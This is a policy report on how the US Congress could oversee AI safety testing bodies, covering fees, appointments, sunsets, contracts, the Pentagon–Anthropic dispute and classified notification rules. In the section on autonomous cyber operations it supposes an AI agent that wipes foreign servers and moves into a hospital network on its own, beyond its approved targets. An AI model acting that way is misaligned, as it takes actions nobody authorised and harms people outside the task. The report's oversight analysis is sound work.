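An agency that charges the companies it oversees can keep working when Congress is late with its budget. It also seems fair for firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the testing their products require. The Great American draft would give CAISI fairly wide power to charge fees, while the FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary recover only the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements. That bill authorises no appropriation, so without these fees the office would depend on whatever money the Commerce Department could spare.

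Fees weaken legislative control when the agency can spend them without the legislature's approval. An unhappy committee can't easily reduce the agency's budget or attach conditions to the next one. The agency also becomes dependent on the companies that pay, which is a bigger risk in AI than in most industries because so few companies build frontier models. If six developers paid equal fees that made up the agency's whole income, losing one would cut that income by a sixth. Charging a fee for each voluntary test would be worse, because a company that disliked a result could take its next model elsewhere.

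Congress can fund an agency through fees and still control its spending. The patent office expects to raise about $5.16 billion from its users in fiscal 2027, but it can spend the money only as the yearly appropriations act allows. The House committee's rules on moving funds also apply to fees. By default, federal officials must hand fees to the Treasury, so an agency needs legal permission to keep them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), for example, includes $12 million in fees that the International Trade Administration may keep. This model would suit an AI safety agency, especially if every large developer paid a yearly fee regardless of its test results. But the fees would not keep the agency open in a shutdown unless Congress let it carry over a reserve.

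The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has more freedom because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Yet in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran OMB, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment. The bureau's funding protected it from Congress but not from a director who wanted it to do less. How much fee funding helps an agency therefore depends a good deal on who appoints its head.

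### Appointing and dismissing the head

The FRONTIER Act would give its main tasks to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. This official would license outside auditors, set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and see the full text of documents that companies publish in redacted form. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days. The Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, although the department's other under secretaries need the president's nomination and the Senate's consent.

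Senate confirmation lets legislators question a nominee at a hearing and in writing, and extract promises, such as to testify when a committee asks. A senator could have asked a nominee in 2026 whether CAISI would resume publishing. The main drawback is delay, since confirmation often takes months and a nominee might still be waiting when the 180 days ran out. An acting official could start the work, but would have less authority to resist the Secretary.

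CAISI's head doesn't need confirmation, and H.R. 9363 would leave the choice to the Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The director's post does require confirmation, as the House Science Committee (2026) notes in its papers for a July budget hearing. Arvind Raman currently holds both jobs, so CAISI's acting head is in a post that requires confirmation, but only because the CAISI job is vacant. Congress should require confirmation for the Under Secretary, whose rules would bind companies. The case is less clear for CAISI, which would have no power to regulate under the bill, because a slow confirmation could do more harm than a weak appointment.

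Confirmation lets legislators control who gets the job, but an appointee confirmed for a fixed term can still be dismissed unless the law adds further protection. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term and needs Senate confirmation, but on 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report. This is a worrying precedent for a body whose work is measurement. CAISI's head has no fixed term, and the White House removed Collin Burns from the post after four days.

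Congress can do little to protect an agency's head from dismissal when one person runs the agency and it has real power. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to extend this protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because officials who exercise substantial executive power must answer to the president. An AI regulator with a single head and similar powers could not rely on the 1935 decision either. The Court moved further in the president's favour in 2025, when it let Trump remove members of several commissions while their cases continued. That December, it heard argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

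The Court has sometimes let Congress restrict the removal of officials whom a department head appoints, but in *Seila Law* it described this exception as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An Under Secretary who writes national rules would not qualify. The Constitution also lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, who work under somebody the Senate has confirmed, so the more firmly Congress shielded the Under Secretary from the Commerce Secretary, the stronger the argument that the post itself needed Senate confirmation. The director under H.R. 9363, who would test models and give advice, is a better candidate for protection, though no court has considered such a post.

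In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. Congress could not give a committee the same power over dismissals, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not take part in removing executive officials except by impeachment. It could, with less legal risk, require the Secretary to send the committees written reasons for dismissing CAISI's director. Presidents have not always obeyed a similar rule for inspectors general, but if the Secretary gave no reasons, a committee would at least have a specific breach to pursue.

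### The five-year limit in H.R. 9363

A sunset is a date on which a power, body or restriction ends unless the legislature renews it. The section of H.R. 9363 that creates the centre would expire five years after enactment, which doesn't quite match the bill's funding period. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the section would end on 1 March 2032, five months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises $20 million.

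Supporters of sunsets argue that legislators rarely revisit an agency unless they have to. This argument is stronger for AI, since a list of duties written in 2027 may be outdated by 2032. An expiry date also shifts bargaining power to Congress, because the executive needs a new law and Congress can demand something in return. When parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire in 2015, opponents of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records used the deadline to help end it. Texas has reviewed most of its agencies about every twelve years since 1977 and has abolished or merged dozens.

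An expiry date can close an agency without anyone deciding to close it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorists. One senator blocked quick passage, the programme's authority expired days later, and two years afterwards Congress had still not revived it. Even when renewal is likely, staff have to plan for failure. A researcher considering a CAISI job in 2031 would know that it might last only a few months. Kratsios's plan to recruit people for short "tours of duty" would limit this problem to roughly the last two years before expiry. But managers would be asking legislators for renewal in those same years, while companies lobbied the legislators too, so that is when publishing an unwelcome test result would be riskiest.

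The sunset in H.R. 9363 has an odder defect, since it would end the duty to report to Congress each year but might not close CAISI. A Commerce Secretary could keep the centre going after 2032 without a statute, as now. The special protection for information that companies give the centre would also end, leaving them to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. Some companies might then cooperate less, and a developer that foresaw the change might start withholding sensitive data in the fourth year.

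The bill also doesn't guarantee that Congress would have good evidence when deciding on renewal, because it says only that the Secretary "may" study the centre's powers, funding and place in the department. Congress could instead require GAO to evaluate the centre 18 months before the deadline, keep the reporting and confidentiality rules in force for as long as the centre operates, and extend the section automatically for one year if neither chamber has voted on renewal. A regulator's strongest powers could have a firmer expiry date, because letting them continue by default is more dangerous than letting an advisory laboratory continue.

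## Contracts, outside evaluators and government purchasing

Much of the money Congress gives an AI safety agency will go to outside companies and specialists who rent it computing, design tests, and do evaluations its own staff can't. The agency also needs early access to unreleased models, which developers usually give for free under voluntary agreements. These agreements matter more than most of the contracts, but a committee that reviews only spending would miss them.

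### Buying tests in a small market

An agency's suppliers are often the firms it tests, or their business partners. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the world's computing power. Google also builds frontier models, and the other two have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency can run an open-weight model on anyone's chips, but a closed model normally runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer may be able to read the test questions. The agency needs the developer's written promise not to keep the questions or train on them, because a model trained on the questions gives a misleading result.

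Contracts can also keep a test's funding secret. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and answers. Under their contract, Epoch could not disclose the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a record score that December. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers who didn't know about the funding couldn't judge the score properly.

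Outside evaluators can develop a conflict of interest after the agency has hired them. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale. A disclosure form from February could not have listed Meta as an owner, so the agency should require an updated form whenever an evaluator's ownership or main clients change.

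Staff also move between the agency and the companies. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company if they hold its shares or are discussing a job there. A stricter rule bars certain officials from taking a contractor's pay for a year, but only if they worked on contracts worth more than $10 million. CAISI's whole yearly budget is about that much, and its access agreements involve no payment, so a tester could examine a model in March and join its developer in April, provided they stepped aside once the job talks began. Banning such moves would make recruiting very hard, but a committee could ask for a yearly count of them and a list of the tests those people had worked on.

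Few firms can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, so the agency will often have a good reason to award a contract without competition. The winner gains the clearances and experience that make it the only qualified supplier, which tends to justify awarding it the next contract the same way.

### Access agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, but it didn't publish the texts. The Commerce Department's page on the later agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft disappeared in May 2026. Because the agency pays nothing under these agreements, it doesn't have to hold a competition, justify its choice of partner or post a notice.

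The terms of a testing agreement largely determine how useful the tests are. A legislator would want to know how long the testers have and whether they get a version of the model without its usual refusals, which shows what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. The publication clause matters just as much. A developer can reasonably ask to check a draft for trade secrets, but if it can also block the conclusions, the agency has a reason to soften them, and outsiders will never know that it did. NIST signed up the members of its AI consortium through cooperative research agreements. These let a federal laboratory keep some results confidential for up to five years, long after a frontier model is obsolete.

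A better standard agreement would always let the agency disclose that it had tested a model, how long it had to run the tests and what the developer withheld. It would also let the agency give the full results to congressional committees in confidence. If developers refused these terms, Congress would have to offer something in return, such as the confidentiality protection in H.R. 9363, or make testing compulsory.

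### Five documents to request

| Document | What to look for | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or access agreement, with amendments | Who can stop publication, and who can end the arrangement | Unpaid agreements may not appear in contract databases |
| Reason for limiting competition | Whether the agency looked for other suppliers | Small purchases need little explanation |
| Conflict-of-interest disclosures | Owners, clients, shareholdings and recent employers | Out of date after a sale or a new client |
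| Record of what the supplier delivered | Whether the tests arrived on time and worked | The agency may accept a report without rerunning anything |
| Changes in cost | The original price next to the current one | Each change looks small |

Federal law sets fairly demanding rules for limiting competition on larger contracts. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires open competition, with exceptions for circumstances such as a single capable supplier, urgency and national security. An official who uses an exception must generally justify it in writing, and the agency must normally post the justification within 14 days of the award. Losing bidders can also protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. Many of CAISI's purchases probably get less scrutiny, because agencies may use simplified procedures for anything up to $350,000.

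Costs can also exceed that limit gradually. Suppose the agency pays $300,000 for a test design and then agrees to four extensions, each adding 20 per cent to the price so far. No single extension looks alarming, but the final price is $622,080, more than double the original.

### Other transaction agreements

An "other transaction" is an agreement that a government body signs under a special statute instead of ordinary procurement law. The name distinguishes it from a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress created the form for NASA in 1958, and the Pentagon now uses it widely for research and prototypes.

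These agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying. The supplier doesn't have to adopt the government's cost accounting standards, certify its costs or accept the standard patent terms. For prototypes, the Pentagon has to hold a competition only as far as practicable, and if a losing bidder protests, GAO will usually decide only whether the Pentagon was entitled to use this type of agreement. Laws against fraud and bribery still apply. The flexibility helps start-ups that have never sold to the government, which might otherwise have to spend months and hire several accountants before they could deliver a test.

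The Pentagon can sign large AI prototype agreements without notifying Congress. It must give the defence committees 30 days' notice only if an agreement exceeds $500 million. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None required notice, although together they could reach $800 million. GAO can normally inspect the records once payments exceed $5 million. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

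An agency needs Congress's permission to use other transactions. If Congress gives CAISI that permission for testing, it should set much lower thresholds, since $500 million is 50 times the centre's yearly budget.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers pay for outside checks themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers developers that, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether it was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The checks would work like this:

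1. The applicant sends the Under Secretary for AI Security a plan naming its methods, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer gives the verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier has to report any serious limit on its work.
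3. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the assessment and explains the cuts.

Sending the assessment to the developer and the government at the same time makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the wording before the government sees it. The licence rules also give verifiers a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

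The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. For a separate yearly compliance audit, the bill bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting pay that depends on the result. It leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulations. A verifier with few clients depends on each of them, even if it charges a flat fee. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the risk of being sued would give them little reason to be careful.

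No committee would automatically receive the assessments, but GAO would report every year to the House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. If a reintroduced bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027 and the first GAO report on 1 March 2028. If the Under Secretary granted the first licence in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier, so the first GAO report would be due before any developer was required to have one.

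GAO can read the Under Secretary's files, but the bill gives it no right to inspect the books of a private verifier working for a private developer. Congress could make later reports more useful by adding that right and requiring GAO to publish the share of each verifier's income that comes from its largest client. The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. If a second verifier repeated a random sample of assessments, GAO could report how often the two verifiers disagreed, which would be better evidence of independence than any disclosure form.

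### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government also buys from the companies it tests, and in 2026 it used its purchasing powers against one of them, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

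On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received formal supply-chain risk designations under two statutes on 4 March. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

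| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology |
| Company's chance to reply | None required by the statute | 30 days, which the agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
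| Notice to Congress | Before the exclusion: the risk, the reasons, and why milder measures would not work | Much the same, plus the officials' joint recommendation; the agency can delay it if urgent |
| Result in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier. Undersecretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto" over lawful military action. According to Michael, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to its limits, and an executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government also argued that a hostile supplier might deliver a poisoned update of a model whose workings nobody fully understands. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues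 more mildly that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a vital tool will work when they need it.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The company could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. Anthropic had also offered to help the military switch to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

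In August Judge Rita Lin in California largely agreed with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair process, and that a contract dispute did not make a supplier a saboteur. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government no longer defended the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute supported it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

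For legislators, the most important finding was that Hegseth had notified congressional committees in six identical letters, none of which contained the required discussion of milder measures. Lin treated this as a serious breach and would not assume that properly informed committees would have done nothing. The committees had not asked for more, although an aide could have quickly found the omission by checking a letter against the statute. Congress could fix this by making an exclusion lapse after 30 days unless the notice is complete. It could also bar the official who negotiates a contract from writing the risk assessment. Pentagon rules already assigned the assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead.

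The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to pause the exclusion, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided in September, held that the Pentagon had acted within its powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statutes' wording may explain part of the split between the courts, since "any person" is much broader than "adversary". The judges also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon's account of the danger.

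Both rulings can be in force at once. Lin's protects Anthropic from the designation under the older law and from the wider bans, while the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and complains that Hegseth gave it no notice or chance to reply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

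The dispute could also affect safety testing, because a company that has seen a government customer turn a disagreement over terms into a security finding may tell CAISI less about its models' faults. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a related worry, that technology contractors can no longer be sure what conduct counts as a supply-chain risk.

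### Auditing secret contracts

The Pentagon can send Congress a classified notice under either statute, and many AI contracts are secret. Secret contracts are usually exempt from public posting, but officials must still write down why they limited competition. GAO auditors with security clearances can read most classified contract files at the Pentagon, compare payments with deliveries and report to the committees in secret.

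GAO has less power to examine the intelligence agencies. It can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the CIA can account for some spending with only a certificate from its director. GAO's access to contracts for the classified model testing that the NSA helps run could therefore depend on whether the government calls the testing intelligence work. Congress could settle the question by stating in law that the testing isn't intelligence work.

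Britain's National Audit Office audits government departments, including the intelligence agencies, and reports to the House of Commons. Its head is an officer of the Commons whom ministers can't dismiss. The office judges whether the government got value for money, but may not question the aims of a policy. It could report that a secret test cost twice its budget, but not that ministers should have tested something else. The Commons Public Accounts Committee questions the responsible civil servants about the office's findings. The auditors brief the committee's chair in confidence on the most secret spending. By convention the chair comes from the opposition, which makes a private deal with ministers less likely. But one MP without expert staff can do little with a technical finding.

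British experience also shows that auditors need to know a project exists. In 1980 the government disclosed that Chevaline, a secret upgrade of the Polaris nuclear missile, had cost about £1 billion. The committee protested that nobody had told it, and ministers promised to inform it of large defence projects, in confidence if necessary. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed plans for Zircon, a spy satellite costing about £500 million, which ministers had not reported to the committee. Requiring the agency to give the auditor a complete list of secret contracts every year would be a better safeguard than a promise to mention the important ones.

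The auditor could publish the number of secret AI contracts, their total value, the share awarded without competition and the overall growth in cost. Because there are few suppliers, exact figures might reveal who had won a contract, so the auditor may have to give ranges or combine two years of data.

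## How secret AI matters reach the US Congress

Auditors can trace spending in a secret programme, but Congress learns what the programme does mainly from notices that the executive must legally send. Different members receive these notices depending on whether the executive labels the work an intelligence activity, a covert action, a military operation or a special access programme, and the same AI system could fit any of these labels.

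| Channel | Who is told | When | Detail | Staff and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Within 14 days of the agency deciding it is reportable | Written notice of what it is and why it matters | Cleared staff usually attend and keep records |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts | The president's written finding | As above |
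| Covert action, limited notice | Gang of Eight | Before it starts | The finding, and reasons for the limit | By convention, no notes and no consulting staff |
| Sensitive military operation | Four defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Written notice | Cleared staff usually see it |
| Military cyber operations | Four defence committees | Every quarter | Briefing by command, with a classified summary | Cleared staff usually attend |
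| Pentagon special access programme | Defence committees | 30 days before it starts | Notice of the programme | Very few staff on the most restricted programmes |

The four defence committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber. Members of Congress don't need security clearances to read secret material, but their staff do. The statutes mostly don't mention staff or notes, so that column describes practice.

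### Intelligence activities and covert actions

Section 3091 of Title 50, the part of US law on national defence, requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still only planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) traces the duty to press reports of intelligence abuses in the 1970s. Each agency decides for itself which activities are significant enough to report, and then has 14 days to report them, so an agency that takes three months to decide has not missed a deadline. The agencies' directive lists a collection technique that departs significantly from earlier ones as an example of a significant activity. An AI system that picked its own surveillance targets would arguably qualify.

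For very sensitive work that isn't covert action, agencies sometimes brief only the "Gang of Four", the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. No statute provides for this, but the committees have accepted it. Block's *Turf Wars* describes a programme that the executive disclosed to only four leaders, on the understanding that they would not discuss it even with colleagues on the intelligence committees.

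*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets stricter rules for covert actions, which are attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a finding that the action is necessary for identifiable foreign policy aims and important to national security. In an emergency, the written version can follow within 48 hours. The finding must name every government body with a significant role and specify whether outsiders will take part. Government contractors don't count as outsiders, so a company that supplied the AI model under contract could go unmentioned.

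The president must normally report a covert action finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can tell only the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and get a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or give the eight a new statement of why access should stay limited. The law doesn't cap the number of extensions. If the president gives no advance notice to anyone, the president must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law doesn't define.

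Congress created the limited notice in 1980, after President Carter waited until a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran was over before telling the intelligence committees about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees and the committees to write procedures for this, but the committees' rules don't appear to contain any.

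None of these members can veto a covert action. They can object in private, and they can ask the committees not to refill the CIA's contingency fund, which usually pays for the first stage. The request would work only if they first told their colleagues what the money was for. Block finds that a suit by the eight against a president who withheld notice would raise very difficult questions about whether a court could hear it.

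### One AI operation under two laws

Suppose that in March 2027 the president wants to disable servers that a foreign state is using to run stolen American AI models. An AI agent will find its own way into the network and choose which machines to wipe, and the United States will hide its role. The operation runs from 5 to 7 March.

If the CIA runs the operation, it is a covert action. The president signs a finding on 1 March and must report it before 5 March, either to both intelligence committees or to the Gang of Eight. If the eight receive the reasons for limited notice on 4 March, the other committee members might see the finding by 31 August, or the president might extend the limit on access.

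If US Cyber Command runs the same operation, the president needs no finding. Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, counts a secret military operation in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity", which the covert-action law excludes. Congress added this rule in 2018. Its negotiators complained that officials had wasted years debating whether such operations required a finding, even though the armed forces already carried out secret activities on land, at sea and in the air without one.

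| | CIA | Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 March | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight receive the finding | No notice required |
| By 7 March | Nothing further | Defence committees receive notice if the agent is an approved cyber weapon |
| By 9 March | Nothing further | Defence committees receive notice if the operation is "sensitive" |
| April to June | Nothing further, unless the action changes significantly | Defence committees hear of it in the quarterly briefing |
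| By 31 August | Full intelligence committees see the finding, or the limit continues | Nothing further |

Under these rules, the intelligence committees would have no right to be told about the military version, and the defence committees would have no right to be told about the CIA version. The chambers' rules reserve seats so that a few legislators sit on both kinds of committee, but notice limited to the Gang of Eight can leave out even those members.

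Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, are right that an operation's label decides who learns of it. Section 395 requires written notice of a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours, and section 396 requires the same for each use of an approved cyber weapon. Malik and colleagues leave out both provisions when they argue that Congress hears of military cyber operations only in quarterly batches, whereas the Pentagon must report a raid on a named person within 48 hours. That comparison relies on section 130f, which covers killings, captures, self-defence and rescues. They propose a 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber operations.

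Those two duties also have gaps. An operation normally counts as sensitive only if it has at least a medium risk of consequences such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The Pentagon makes most of these estimates itself. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for a later conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but it still covers only operations intended to achieve a "cyber effect". If an AI agent spent a year secretly mapping a foreign power grid, the operation might not meet that definition until someone ordered the agent to shut off the power.

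Autonomous agents also make the deadlines harder to apply. The 48 hours in section 395 run from the end of an operation, but an operation run by an agent that works continuously may have no obvious end. For CIA operations, the president must report any "significant change" to an approved action. The president must consider matters such as risk to life and new legal authorities, which assumes that a person has decided on the change. If the agent moved from the servers into a hospital's network on its own, officials might not know there was anything to report. Congress could run the deadline from the authorisation of an autonomous operation and require a second notice whenever the system goes outside its approved targets.

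The quarterly briefing is useful because it helps members see patterns from quarter to quarter. Under section 484, senior officials from the Pentagon, Cyber Command and the Joint Chiefs must describe each command's operations, any new presidential directives and the readiness of the cyber forces. They must also supply a classified summary sheet and an unclassified memorandum. A committee could ask for the summary sheet to include the number of operations that let software choose a target without a person's approval.

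### Where CAISI's secret tests would go

H.R. 9363 would let CAISI and developers agree on classified evaluations. Under the bill's latest available text, the House Science Committee's June substitute, the yearly report goes only to that committee and Senate Commerce. The reporting clause doesn't mention a classified annex or require a list of classified tests. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but the bill provides no similar route to Congress.

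The Commerce Secretary could still attach a secret annex for both committees to read, but would not have to. The intelligence committees would be a poor substitute, because CAISI isn't an intelligence agency and testing an American model for bioweapons risk is hardly an intelligence activity. If the NSA ran the same test, the intelligence committees would have a much better claim to be told about it.

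If Congress labels classified model testing as intelligence work, it would strengthen the intelligence committees' right to be notified but could weaken GAO's right to the records. Any other label would do the reverse. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by creating a separate notification requirement for model tests, whoever runs them.

Special access programmes are reported to another group in Congress. If the Commerce Department ran one, section 3348 of Title 50 would require it to give 30 days' notice before the programme began and to report every February. The notice and reports would go to congressional leaders, the committees that authorise and fund the department, and the main oversight committee in each chamber. But the Commerce Secretary cannot create such a programme without the president's permission, so CAISI's testers would be more likely to join one at the Pentagon.

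Section 119 of Title 10 then requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees 30 days before a programme starts, but according to a note to the statute, the section's yearly reporting duties ended in December 2021. The Secretary of Defense can also withhold details from a required report and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The House Science Committee might authorise CAISI's budget without knowing what some of the centre's best testers were working on.

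A better reporting clause would require a classified annex and send it to the intelligence and armed services committees as well as the two committees in the bill. The public report could give the number of classified evaluations. For example, if it showed that CAISI had completed 30 tests and classified 12, members would know how much to ask for without the report revealing what any test had found.

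### The secret budget and its AI clauses

Congress authorises most intelligence spending in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives one public total, a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. The individual amounts are in a classified schedule that has the legal force of a public law. An AI testing programme costing $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget, would be about 0.12 per cent of that total, so an outsider could not detect it from yearly changes in the total.

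Secret spending has legal limits. Intelligence agencies can generally spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised, may not spend it on anything Congress has refused to fund, and need a presidential finding before paying for covert action. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, any senator can read the classified schedule under the committee's rules. A senator from outside the committee still has to know what to look for, and probably has to look without staff.

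The annual defence acts impose more specific duties on AI. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 set up a Pentagon steering committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), with a report due to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. That report could overlap heavily with anything CAISI wrote about emerging capabilities, but it would go to different legislators.

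The newest intelligence bills would add to these duties. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in May by 14 votes to 3, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes measures to make the agencies more accountable for their use of AI, including in decisions that could kill people.

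The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. The bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that it would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. The committee debated the bill in private, as it usually does. Because these clauses mostly concern how intelligence agencies use AI, legislators could learn a good deal from them about an agency's surveillance tools but nothing about whether the underlying model had passed a safety test.

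### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

The best-documented test of these channels is the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme, which began after the attacks of September 2001. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study found that the CIA first described its harsh methods to the committee's leaders in September 2002, after officers had used them. The chair, Bob Graham, asked for more information. The CIA did not answer, and its staff noted in internal messages that Graham would leave the committee in January. The committee's other members learned of the methods only on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

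Officials disagreed about which rules had applied. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2009 that Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate that the programme was not a covert action, so briefings on it should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had given a conflicting account.

Members and the CIA also disagreed about what the briefings had covered. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, who had attended one in 2002 as the senior Democrat on the House committee, recalled hearing that the CIA was not using waterboarding, a form of near-drowning. The CIA's records described a briefing on methods its officers had already used. The agency also said it had briefed Graham on four dates. Graham checked his detailed daily notebooks and found that three of those briefings had not happened, which the CIA conceded. Since 2010 the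 law has required the president to record which members receive a covert-action finding and when, but it still doesn't require an agreed record of what anyone said.

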